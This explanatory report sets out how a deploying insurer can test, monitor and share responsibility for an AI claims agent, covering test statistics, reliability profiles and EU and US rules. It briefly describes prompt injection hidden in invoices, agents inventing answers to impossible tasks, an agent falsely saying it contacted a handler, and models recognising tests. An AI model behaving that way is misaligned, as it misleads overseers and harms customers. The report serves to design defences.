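Suppose three insurers use the same model, with true failure rates of 0.1%, 0.8% and 5%, and an evaluator gives them all an upper bound of 6%. The bound is correct for all three. If regulators accept only bounds of 1% or less, all three insurers fail, including the two whose true rates are below 1%. If regulators accept bounds up to 10%, all three pass, including one whose agent fails fifty times as often as the best. In both cases, regulators can't use the bound to tell the insurers apart because it is the same for all three.

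How much this matters depends on how much harm a false alarm does. The claims agent doesn't need a shell, so an insurer loses nothing by banning shells. A software company that did the same would have to give up its coding agent. Similarly, the extra safeguards that several developers added in 2025 because of biological weapons barely affect an insurer, but they may cause a model to refuse a biologist's legitimate question. Such refusals may be worth accepting to guard against a harm that could kill thousands of people.

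For ordinary failures, a deployer usually needs a tighter bound. The missing facts are often simple, such as whether the model's shell can reach customer records or what share of claims involves photographs. An insurer deploying the model can look these up, then test the cases that the upstream evaluator had to assume would fail.

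## Testing by the deployer

The insurer has its own customer records, payment software, document checker and handlers who approve larger claims, all of which an upstream evaluator can only imitate. It can run the claims agent with all of these before any customer depends on the result. It also has only one configuration to test, which is much less work than testing every configuration someone might build. Only the insurer is likely to find local problems such as an old note containing a promise to pay without checks, or a document checker that has inherited access to the payment tool.

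### Stating what the test covers

The insurer starts by recording the exact configuration: the model version and the company that hosts it, the scaffold release, the full instructions, every tool, the payment limit, the records a search can return and the document checker's permissions. Otherwise it can't tell later whether the agent it is running is the one it tested.

It then states what the agent may and may not do, in terms that a test can contradict. No test can show that an agent failed to "handle payments responsibly", but a test can show that it paid more than £1,000 on one claim. The insurer's list might look like this:

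- The agent may read the claimant's own file, ask for documents and pay up to £1,000 per claim into the bank account named on the policy.
- It must not open other customers' files, change account details, send records outside the company or split a payment to stay under the limit.
- It must pass a claim to a handler if the claim involves an injury, suspected fraud or contradictory documents.

Linking each test to an item on the list makes failures easier to fix. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners. One of them works this way, starting from unwanted outcomes and turning them into requirements. When a test fails, that practitioner knows which requirement the product missed. Other teams collected results but couldn't use them to improve the product, because they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the search system or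 the model had caused a failure.

### Building a realistic test environment

Singapore AISI recommends that testers access a system the same way its users do, with faithful copies of its tools, filters and stored history, but isolated from live services. The insurer would test a copy of its claims system in which the payment service records payments without sending money and outgoing email is not delivered.

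Old claims are the obvious source of test cases, and they include the handlers' decisions, although some of those decisions were wrong. The insurer should first remove personal details from the files, but this can also remove what makes the cases difficult. If it deletes every handwritten note because some contain names, it also deletes the note that would have misled the agent. AI Verify Foundation's *Unique x QuantPi* (2025) describes a Singapore pilot that tested an AI product for finance, where preparing varied, anonymised data was one of the main obstacles. The pilot's list of risks included oversharing of client data, but its tests concentrated on accuracy and faithfulness to the source.

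Test files should also be as long and messy as real ones. In *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of 94 tasks from seven companies, agents combining figures from several financial documents put about 5% of the figures in the wrong place when there were fewer than 20, and about 25% when there were more than 100. An insurer that tested its agent only on one-page invoices could badly underestimate the agent's errors on a large building repair.

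The test cases need to include some where the agent should stop. When *AlphaEval* gave agents purchasing problems with no possible solution, the agents invented one in most responses. A claims agent might similarly settle a claim when the documents are too contradictory to support any decision. Other adverse cases include hidden instructions in an invoice, a policy database that doesn't respond and a customer who demands immediate payment.

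The agent may pay the right amount after opening three other customers' files, or tell a customer that a handler is reviewing the claim when it never contacted one. Checking only the final payment would miss both problems, so Singapore AISI advises evaluators to examine the steps as well as the outcome, and to compare what an agent did with what it said it did.

### How many runs the insurer needs

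Suppose the insurer plans these tests, using a different case for every run:

| Type of case | Runs | Failure rate still possible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims from last year | 600 | 0.5% |
| Claims close to or above £1,000 | 60 | 5% |
| Emails and invoices with hidden instructions | 300 | 1% |
| Missing or contradictory replies from tools | 60 | 5% |
| Claims the agent should pass to a handler | 60 | 5% |

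The last column follows from the rule of three, at 95% confidence. Sixty runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 5%. If 200 claims a month are close to the limit, that could mean about ten mistakes a month. If the agent's true failure rate on these claims is 1%, all sixty runs will succeed about 55% of the time.

The figure for hidden instructions needs particular caution because it applies only to attacks like the ones the insurer tried, and a fraudster whose first attempt fails can try another wording.

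The 1,080 runs cost £108 at ten pence each. Checking them costs far more, because it takes 90 hours of handlers' time if each run needs five minutes. A program can check simple rules, such as whether any payment exceeded the limit, so handlers only need to judge whether each decision was fair.

The insurer should also repeat some cases, because an agent that can handle a claim may not do so every time. If it handles a particular claim correctly 80% of the time, the chance of at least one success in five attempts (pass@5) is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%. The chance of five successes (pass^5) is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The insurer needs the agent to succeed each time, so pass^5 is the better measure for handling claims, while pass@5 suits attacks, where one success may be enough. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found a substantial gap between the two measures in every model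 it tested. A related paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), compared 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

### Deciding what blocks release

Before testing, the insurer needs to decide which results would stop the release. Singapore AISI suggests two kinds of threshold. Some failures are unacceptable however rarely they occur, so a single one blocks release until the evaluator has fixed the problem and tested again. For the rest, the evaluator can compare the system with its previous version, a similar product or human performance.

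The insurer might put any disclosure of customer records in the unacceptable group. For ordinary decisions, it might require the agent to make fewer errors than the insurer's own claims handlers, who get 2% of claims wrong. The agent would just meet that standard with six errors in the 600 ordinary claims, because the 95% upper limit on its error rate would be slightly under 2%.

Clean runs can't rule out a failure, so where the insurer can't accept even one, it should use ordinary software to prevent it, for example by refusing a second payment on the same claim. The insurer can test that refusal directly, and the results are much more repeatable than a language model's.

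Retesting after a failure creates another problem. An agent with a true failure rate of 5% has only a 4.6% chance of completing sixty runs without a failure. But if the insurer makes ten small changes that don't help, and runs sixty fresh cases after each, the chance that at least one set is clean is

1 − (1 − 0.046)¹⁰ ≈ 38%

The insurer should therefore report every round of tests, not just the one that passed. If it decides beforehand to allow one failure, it needs 93 runs instead of about 60 to support the same 5% limit.

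### When to test again

A result applies to the configuration in the record, so a change to the configuration can make it out of date. Not every change calls for all 1,080 runs. A reasonable plan might be:

| Change | Cases to run again |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | All |
| New scaffold release | All, or a fixed sample if releases are frequent |
| New tool or access to more records | Hidden instructions, plus new cases that use the tool with the existing ones |
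| Reworded instructions | Ordinary claims, claims near the limit and claims to pass on |
| Higher payment limit | Claims near the new limit |
| Different model or permissions for the document checker | Every case with an invoice |
| New type of claim, or a new way to submit one | New cases written for it |

A deployer needs to retest most fully when it switches to a new model, even if that model scored better in evaluations run before configuration. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), some companies reported that newer models broke workflows built around older ones, so they kept the old models running alongside the new ones.

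The insurer may not know about every change, because a provider or hosting company can alter how it runs a model without changing the model's name. The insurer could check for such changes by running the same 50 test claims every day, at a cost of £5 a day. Suppose the agent normally fails on 1% of them, and an unannounced change raises this to 10%. An alarm set to go off at three or more failures in a day would do so on about 89% of days after the change, compared with one day in 72 before it. The same alarm would almost never detect a rise from 0.1% to 1%, although that is also a tenfold increase.

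### The Agent Reliability Profile

One insurer's tests are hard for anyone else to interpret. In its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to the international body that monitors the financial system, the non-profit AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons complains that banks build their own internal tests and AI providers cite different ones, leaving auditors and regulators with little they can compare. In September 2026, MLCommons and several co-authors circulated a possible solution, a standard record called the Agent Reliability Profile. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. Mike Hsu, the first author, is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

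A profile covers one deployed agent, not a model or product. It contains a claim that the agent works reliably within a boundary, which has four axes. The claims agent's boundary might look like this:

| Axis | What it covers | Claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | How much the agent does alone and who takes over if it can't continue, from T0 (takes no actions) to T4 (acts without approval inside limits that software enforces) | T3: handles a claim alone and asks a handler for help when needed |
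| Operational design domain | The setting in which the agent is meant to work | Household claims that existing customers send by email |
| Action class | Permitted and prohibited actions, graded by how hard they are to undo and how serious they are | May read files, write to customers, make payments and delegate. May not change account details |
| Control envelope | The safeguards around the agent | Payment limit in software, access to one file at a time, activity log |

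Evidence of actual behaviour can override the official settings when classifying an agent. At tier T2, a person must approve every important action. If the logs show reviewers approving everything immediately without reading it, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3, whatever its settings. They suggest occasionally giving reviewers a harmless but incorrect proposal, blocked from taking effect, to see whether they notice the error. If the insurer tested its handlers this way and they approved 15 of 60 planted errors, it would know that human approval was stopping only about three quarters of such mistakes.

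A profile also has floors, conditions the agent must meet however well it performs on average. In an example about investigating financial crime, one floor is that the agent must not make up facts in its written account of a case.

The three levels of assurance use the same form but require different evidence:

| Level | Name | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asserted | The institution compiles its documents and settings but runs no tests |
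| 2 | Validated | The institution tests the agent in its own environment |
| 3 | Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests |

Even Level 1 may reveal a fault, such as a login that lets the agent edit records its policy only allows it to read. An agent can have a different level on each of the four axes, and its overall level is the lowest of them. A separate label marks agents that an independent assessor has tested in a shared environment, so that institutions can compare them. Those results are weaker evidence of how an agent behaves in its own workplace.

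A claim lapses at the end of a stated period or after a material change, whichever comes first. The period is one month in both worked examples. Changes that normally void a profile include a new domain, a more consequential type of action, the removal of an important safeguard, new routes for delegation, and a change of model or scaffold that could alter tested behaviour. The claim also stops applying if the agent acts outside its boundary.

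These rules fit the evidence on how configurations affect behaviour, but they could be expensive to follow. A scaffold with 1.5 stable releases a week could void a profile six times in a month. Hsu and colleagues don't specify which changes need a full retest and which need only a partial one. They also don't specify how many runs are enough. Level 2 sets no minimum, so one insurer's Level 2 profile could be based on twenty runs and another's on 20,000.

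The paper is a working draft, and as of early December 2026 no institution appears to have published results from a pilot. Hsu and colleagues plan to begin by checking whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words, and they ask readers whether the pace of AI development could make the approach obsolete. The format is a sensible way to make claims precise, but nobody has shown that agents with better profiles cause fewer incidents. MLCommons presents itself as neutral, and its non-profit status supports that claim, but its members include many leading technology companies with an interest in wider adoption.

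### A ceiling for platforms with thousands of agents

Completing a separate profile by hand is impractical when employees create agents every day. According to Hsu and colleagues, the bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its Eliza platform. At the payments company Stripe, a platform connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and teams use these to build and change their own agents.

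For these platforms, the draft proposes a Platform Baseline Profile, which states an upper limit on what any agent built on the platform can do. The platform's software has to enforce this limit by making prohibited actions unavailable, because a written policy would depend on thousands of people following it. The platform also has to keep a fixed register of approved tools, isolate data that a session has no permission to use, and record the permissions each session received.

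An agent on the platform still has its own profile, which refers to the platform's profile for the shared safeguards. The platform can generate most of a Level 1 profile automatically. If anyone finds a session that exceeded the ceiling, the platform's claim fails, and so does every agent profile that depends on it. This strict rule is also a serious weakness, because one fault could leave thousands of agents without valid profiles on the same day.

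The ceiling makes it unnecessary to list every configuration, just as clearing the largest set of tools clears all the smaller ones. It also has the same drawback, since a useful ceiling may still allow harm. For example, a platform that permits outside email, customer records and messaging would need another rule to prevent one session from combining all three. Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge that a ceiling is no evidence that an agent does its work well.

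### What deployers test in practice

Surveys suggest that most deployers do much less than this. In late 2025, LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* collected 1,340 responses, mostly from technology companies. About 89% of organisations could observe what their agents did, but only 52% ran them on test sets. Among those with agents in use, 23% did no evaluation. LangChain sells tools for observing and evaluating agents, so its respondents may be more interested in testing than most deployers are.

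Other studies found even less formal testing. Pan and colleagues studied 20 deployed agents in detail and found that 15 of the teams had no curated set of tasks with expected answers. These teams relied on comparing versions in use, user feedback and monitoring. In a separate survey question, 74% of the 31 people who answered said humans checked their agents' results. *AlphaEval* includes a survey of 27 companies linked to a start-up accelerator. Only 11% had structured test data with automated evaluation, and 26% had no explicit criteria for success.

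The figures of 52%, 25% and 11% measure different things, from any use of a test set to a full automated system. The three surveys describe practice about a year ago, and none of their samples represents all deployers. They also don't show how many deployers test for prohibited actions or hidden instructions. Pan and colleagues report that the teams they interviewed prioritized quality and correctness over security, although 69% of the agents in their survey retrieved confidential data.

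Much of the informal testing is still useful. Twelve of the practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed begin with "vibe checks", in which they try the product and form an impression. A handler who experiments with the claims agent for an afternoon may notice a problem that nobody would have thought to put in a test set. But an afternoon's impressions can't support a numerical limit on failures, and the next person to test the agent can't reproduce them.

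Many companies compensate by giving agents less freedom. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of surveyed agents took no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Some could only read data or make suggestions. For a company with little testing experience, such limits may reduce risk more than another hundred test runs would.

### What deployers lack

Time and skill limit the testing a deployer can do. Singapore AISI's list of what evaluators need includes the ability to produce realistic test data, check the reliability of automated graders and connect to the system under test, as well as knowledge of the field and its laws. A large insurer may have people with each of these skills, but a small one may have only one software engineer. Pan and colleagues found that collecting and labelling test data took months in some regulated fields.

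Deployers also have less access to the model than its developer does. They usually can't examine its internal states for signs that it has recognised a test. They normally don't receive the versions with fewer safeguards that developers give to some outside evaluators, so the insurer can't easily tell whether a model that always refuses to split a payment would do it if asked more cleverly. The provider's terms may also restrict attempts to get past the model's safeguards, so the insurer may need permission before running realistic attacks.

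The insurer also has an interest in passing its own test, because it has spent money on the agent and expects to save more by using it. The people who choose the cases, judge borderline results and decide when to stop testing may therefore all prefer a good result. MLCommons argues that evidence is more credible when the party producing it isn't grading its own work. An outside assessor could help by choosing some cases and keeping them secret until the test, although an assessor who depends on the insurer for future business also has a reason to be lenient.

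### Staged rollout and monitoring

Only real use shows how often each kind of claim arrives and how customers respond to the agent. The insurer can learn some of this before the agent makes any decisions. *From More to Better* (2026) describes shadow evaluation, in which a new model and the current one receive the same live inputs but users see only the current one's response. The insurer could run the agent alongside its human handlers in the same way. The agent would propose a decision on each new claim, and the handler would decide without seeing the proposal.

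Shadow evaluation tests the agent on the real mix of claims without letting it pay anyone. It works less well for long exchanges, because if the agent would have asked for a photograph but the handler asked for a receipt, nobody knows how the customer would have replied to the agent. It also gives the agent real records and hostile emails, so the insurer has to block the agent's outgoing messages and web requests.

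After that, the insurer can let the agent handle a small share of claims and increase the share if the results are good. A small share limits the damage but also delays the discovery of rare failures. Suppose the insurer receives 2,000 claims a month and the agent pays the wrong person on one claim in 1,000:

| Share of claims | Claims a month | Average wait for the first wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
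| 5% | 100 | 10 months |
| 25% | 500 | 2 months |
| 100% | 2,000 | 2 weeks |

A month without incidents at the 5% stage is therefore weak evidence that the agent is ready for every claim. The insurer could keep the agent's payment limit at £100 during the early stages, which would let the agent handle more claims while limiting the cost of each mistake.

The table is also accurate only if the insurer notices each wrong payment immediately. Pan and colleagues found that AI agents in insurance often get feedback only through later consequences, such as financial losses. If the insurer takes three months to discover a wrong payment, an agent handling every claim will have processed 6,000 more claims by then.

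Reviewing a sample of decisions can shorten that delay. At two of the companies Pan and colleagues studied, a language model scores its confidence in each result, and people review the low-confidence results plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample can catch errors in the high-confidence results, but it finds few rare failures. If handlers review a random 5% of the claims agent's payments and two a month are wrong, they will find a wrong one about every ten months.

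Use also changes after launch. Customers may learn which descriptions get a claim paid quickly, and fraudsters will keep using the methods that work. The insurer can add each confirmed failure to its test cases, so that the next model or scaffold must handle it before release. The insurer also needs a tested way to stop the agent and return claims to handlers, because it may not be able to recover payments.

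## Dividing the work between evaluators and deployers

The insurer can build on an upstream evaluator's tests of the model, but it needs to know what the results depend on. The evaluator can pass this on as a conditional claim that a stated property holds if the configuration stays within stated limits. The evaluator is then responsible for showing that the property holds within those limits, and the insurer for staying within them. Car makers and their suppliers already divide safety work this way, but AI law requires only parts of this arrangement.

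### Parts designed for an unknown car

A chip supplier has much the same problem as an upstream evaluator. It may sell one chip to several car makers, who put it in steering systems, brakes or windows. Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context* says that component makers often did not know exactly how their parts would be used in the vehicle. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of car electronics, addresses this with the "safety element out of context", which has its own clause in the guidelines from ISO (2012). Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of a chipmaker's safety manual, defines it as a safety-related element "not developed in the context of a specific item".

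The work goes roughly as follows:

1. The supplier assumes a use for the part, such as power steering, and works out what the part must do to be safe there.
2. It writes down the conditions the part needs. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, lists assumptions of use, such as timing limits and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle, and assumptions of environment, such as electrical characteristics.
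3. It designs, analyses and tests the part against the assumed requirements.
4. It writes a safety manual that tells the car maker how to integrate, configure and test the part.
5. The car maker checks every assumption against the real car. Microchip requires integrators to fulfil all of them.

Suppose the supplier assumes that a separate circuit will restart the chip within 10 milliseconds if the chip stops responding, but the circuit in one car takes 50. The supplier's safety result does not cover that car. The car maker can fit a faster circuit, ask the supplier to redo the analysis, or show that 50 milliseconds is safe in that car.

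According to Electronic Specifier, many component makers criticised the idea at first, but most later organised their production around it. That suggests the method can work, though it doesn't show that suppliers think of every assumption that matters.

The method is harder to apply to a language model. Many of the assumptions made about a chip concern quantities that engineers can measure, such as voltage and time. If a chip works at 20 and at 60 degrees, physics gives engineers good reason to expect it to work at 40. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a model will behave under a system prompt that falls between two tested ones.

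### A conditional claim for the claims agent

Let L be the set of configurations within the limits, and let P(c) mean that configuration c has the property. The evaluator claims that

P(c) holds for every c in L

The insurer then has to show only that its own configuration is in L.

Suppose an evaluator builds a mock insurance office and tests whether the agent can be tricked into paying the wrong account. It might offer this claim: *if the seven conditions below hold, the agent pays an account not named on the policy on at most one claim in 1,000, at 95% confidence.*

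| Condition | How the insurer can check it | A choice that voids the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model version, run by its developer | Contract and service records | Moving to a cheaper hosting company |
| One of three named scaffold releases | Version number | Leaving automatic updates on |
| One of ten approved sets of instructions | Compare the texts | Adding "settle simple claims the same day" |
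| Tools for email, records search and payments, and no others | List of connected tools | Connecting the photograph service |
| A search returns only the claimant's file | Try to open another customer's file | Opening the whole archive |
| The document checker has no payment tool and replies on a fixed form | Inspect its permissions | Letting it inherit the claims agent's tools |
| Household claims in English, in the tested mix, with hidden instructions in at most one in ten | Review a sample of recent claims | Accepting travel claims |

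The insurer can check the first six conditions fairly well. It can only estimate the last one, because it won't notice every hidden instruction.

Supporting the claim for every permitted configuration takes many more runs than supporting it for one. Three scaffold releases and ten sets of instructions give 30 permitted configurations. By the rule of three, each needs 3,000 runs without a failure to support an upper limit of one in 1,000 on its failure rate, so the evaluator needs 90,000 runs, which cost £9,000 at ten pence each. If the evaluator spread 3,000 runs over all 30 configurations, each would get only 100, enough to support a limit of about 3%. The insurer might be using a configuration that fails on 2% of insurance claims, which would still have about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of passing all 100 of its runs.

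If the insurer breaks a condition, the evaluator's result no longer covers the agent. The agent may still be safe, but the insurer needs its own evidence. If the insurer wants to use the photograph service, it can test the agent with photographs or have a handler use the service instead.

An insurer may also go outside the tested settings by making one stricter. Suppose another of the evaluator's claims covers split payments and assumes a payment limit of £1,000. If the insurer lowers the limit to £500, the agent has a new reason to split the payment for an £800 insurance claim. The evaluator should therefore list the values it tested and not assume that lower values are safe.

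Adding conditions makes a claim easier to support but less useful. If each of the seven conditions held in 90% of deployments, independently of the others, only about 48% of deployments would meet all seven. The evaluator could offer a second, weaker claim for insurers that connect more tools, but it would have to test the larger set of tools too.

### What "known" and "reasonably foreseeable" leave out

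The European Union asks some developers to test likely configurations. It does so in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of its Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The chapter applies to the most advanced models. Its chairs assumed while drafting that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter.

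Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum standards for elicitation by developers that sign the Code. A developer must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. It must also match the "expected use context", for example with equivalent scaffolds or tools. That context depends on integrations "planned or considered for the model". It also depends on integrations already in use with similar models, but only if these are "known to the Signatory and the Signatory cannot exclude a similar use".

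The chapter's second recital, an introductory statement of principle, is broader. It calls for assessments to include the system architecture, other software and computing resources "as reasonably foreseeable". Here is how the two standards might apply to facts about the claims agent:

| Fact | Known to the developer? | Reasonably foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies connect models to email and payments | Yes | Yes |
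| Insurers let agents settle small claims | If customers or the press have reported it | Yes |
| This insurer's document checker inherits the payment tool | No | As a common mistake, but not at this insurer |
| The photograph service, launched after the model's release | No | Perhaps as a type of tool, but not how it behaves |
| An old note in a customer's file reads "settle without further checks" | No | Hardly |

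"Known" also discourages developers from studying how customers use their models, because each integration they learn of adds to what they must test. "Reasonably foreseeable" avoids this problem because it depends on what a careful developer would expect. It is harder to apply fairly, though, since almost any failure looks foreseeable after it has happened.

Neither standard leads to the conditional claim in the table above, because the chapter is about systemic risks, of which it names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A developer could build a perfect copy of the insurer's office and use it only to test whether the agent would help with a cyberattack, and nothing in Appendix 3.2 would require the developer to count wrong payments.

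The chapter does require signatories to keep learning about their models after release. They must monitor models on the market, take account of serious incidents, and run lighter evaluations at trigger points. These points may include changes in a model's affordances, such as its access to tools. Another recital encourages agreements to share information with the companies that build on a model. Such an agreement could make the insurer's configuration "known", if the insurer wanted to disclose it.

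### When a deployer becomes a provider

The AI Act's terms differ from those used so far. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority. If the insurer has customers in Ireland and builds its own claims agent on a model it buys, it is both the provider and the deployer of the agent, while the model's developer is the provider of the model. "Agent" is not a legal category, but the European Commission confirms in its published answers on the Act that the rules for systems and models cover agents.

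Article 53 requires model providers to give companies that build systems on their models enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the intended tasks, the types of system the model can be part of, and how it interacts with outside software, but not evaluation results or the scaffold used to produce them. A developer could therefore meet this minimum without telling the insurer under what conditions any safety result holds.

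Article 25 of the EU AI Act sets out when another company takes over a provider's duties for a high-risk system, one whose use the Act treats as especially sensitive. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists the three ways this can happen: the company sells someone else's system under its own name, substantially modifies it, or repurposes a system for a high-risk use. For example, a small broker that rents a ready-made claims agent is only a deployer, but it would become a provider if it used the agent to set prices for life insurance, which is on the Act's high-risk list.

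The definition of a substantial modification works much like a conditional claim. It covers a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider can therefore assess some changes in advance, and its customers can then make them freely. According to the European Commission, a substantial modification may require a new conformity assessment, which a high-risk system must pass before use.

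A company that modifies the model itself faces a different test. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that it becomes a provider of the model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Connecting tools and writing instructions involves no training, so by that test the insurer could give its agent access to every customer record and payment account without becoming responsible for the model.

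Article 26 of the EU AI Act gives deployers of high-risk systems their own duties. They must follow the provider's instructions for use, which are the Act's closest equivalent to a car part's safety manual. They must also assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, tell the provider about serious problems, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Any input data they control must be relevant and representative.

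These duties do not apply yet, because the EU amended the Act in 2026:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| The EU AI Office's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people when they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Most high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as pricing life insurance | 2 December 2027 |
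| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2028 |

*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the two later dates, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) also puts full effect in 2028. Some of the Commission's answers still show the earlier dates. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment was mostly cosmetic and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time", leaving excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

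The new dates make little difference to the claims agent because settling household claims is not on the high-risk list. The Act requires the insurer to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system, but not to test whether the agent pays the right people.

### What American bank examiners look for

American insurers answer mainly to the states, but federal bank guidance covers a similar situation, in which a bank builds on a model it bought. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on April 17, 2026. It replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

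Much of the Federal Reserve's guidance on banks' use of models would suit AI agents well. The Federal Reserve advises banks to validate models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret, and to do further analysis before using a model beyond its original purpose. It also advises them to consider how models interact and whether several depend on the same assumptions. But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are novel and rapidly evolving. The Federal Reserve leaves banks to choose suitable controls for those systems under their general risk management.

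The exclusion makes some sense. SR 26-2 defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which a bank can compare with later outcomes. An agent that opens files and sends payments produces actions, which need different tests. Still, it is odd that a bank has detailed federal guidance for a formula that predicts late payments but, in this document, almost none for an agent that moves money.

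The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which co-issued SR 26-2, has since filled part of the gap. The OCC's November 4 bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), announced a framework for examiners who assess how banks use AI, which the current administration calls "super intelligence". The bulletin describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems and suggests grading risk by consequences and autonomy instead of technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start transactions could therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

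Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank may document before deployment and again after a material change. This includes what the agent is and isn't designed to do, who can start it, which data and systems it may access, and what actions it can take. A bank with such a record could quickly check whether it meets an evaluator's conditions. However, the framework is not binding and addresses only banks, so it cannot make a model developer state what is true of the model under those conditions. The agencies also plan to seek public comment on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to an OCC (2026) bulletin about SR 26-2.

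### Who should be responsible for what

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, commented on an early version of the Code. It argued that the Code should include only practices that developers can carry out "exclusively at the model layer". It objected to making developers evaluate a model for all relevant existing and future deployments, and warned that monitoring customers' systems could invade their privacy. It said developers should investigate the reports they receive and leave system-level risks to the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

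Nobody could test every future deployment, so the objection to requiring it is sound. Testing under the final Code covers only integrations that are planned, under consideration or known. The paper's answer for other deployments is weaker because it relies on the high-risk rules to cover the deployed system. Those rules mostly do not apply until December 2027 and never apply to the claims agent. When the European Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would remain unregulated. If developers tested only the model, many combinations of model, tools and data would undergo no legally required testing.

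The same paper argues that listing permitted high-risk systems or "restricted tasks" for a model could confuse the companies that build on it. A vague or overlong list might well confuse them. But a conditional claim depends on such limits, and a deployer that doesn't know which uses a result covers is likely to assume the result covers its own use.

The Code's requirement that developers anticipate common uses is efficient. If 1,000 insurers connect the same model to email and payments, one good test of that combination by the developer can save each insurer from repeating the basic work. The developer also has more access to the model than the insurers do. But the developer's tests still miss unusual configurations, private records and tools that appear later. They may also favour uses common among large customers, because the developer hears about those first.

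Others would make the final judgement at deployment. Vishwarupe and colleagues hold that model-level tests alone cannot establish how a deployed system behaves, so the Agent Reliability Profile certifies one agent in one setting. SR 26-2 makes a similar point about conventional models: "a similar model at two different banking organizations may present different risks". For ordinary failures such as wrong payments, this view is the most convincing of the three, because the insurer can test the combination it actually uses and change it.

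Leaving all testing to deployers works badly. No insurer has a reason to check whether the model it uses could help someone build a weapon, and few could do so competently. Private testing also wastes evidence. If 1,000 insurers each ran 300 tests with no failures, without sharing the results, each could claim only that its failure rate was at most 1%. If they all used the same configuration and handled the same mix of claims, their pooled 300,000 tests would support a limit of 0.001%. Real configurations differ, so the gain would be smaller, but an upstream evaluator that collected the results could at least learn which differences matter.

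Conditional claims let evaluators and deployers combine these approaches. The developer or an outside evaluator tests a common range of configurations, and each deployer tests whatever falls outside it. Neither evaluators nor deployers would own the photograph service, however. Its maker may not know that an AI agent reads its replies, and could change them suddenly. Unlike a car maker buying chips, the insurer may have no safety manual to check and no right to be told about changes. The insurer could ask for both in its contract. It could also give the agent only the estimated repair cost, as a number, so that no text from the service reaches the model.
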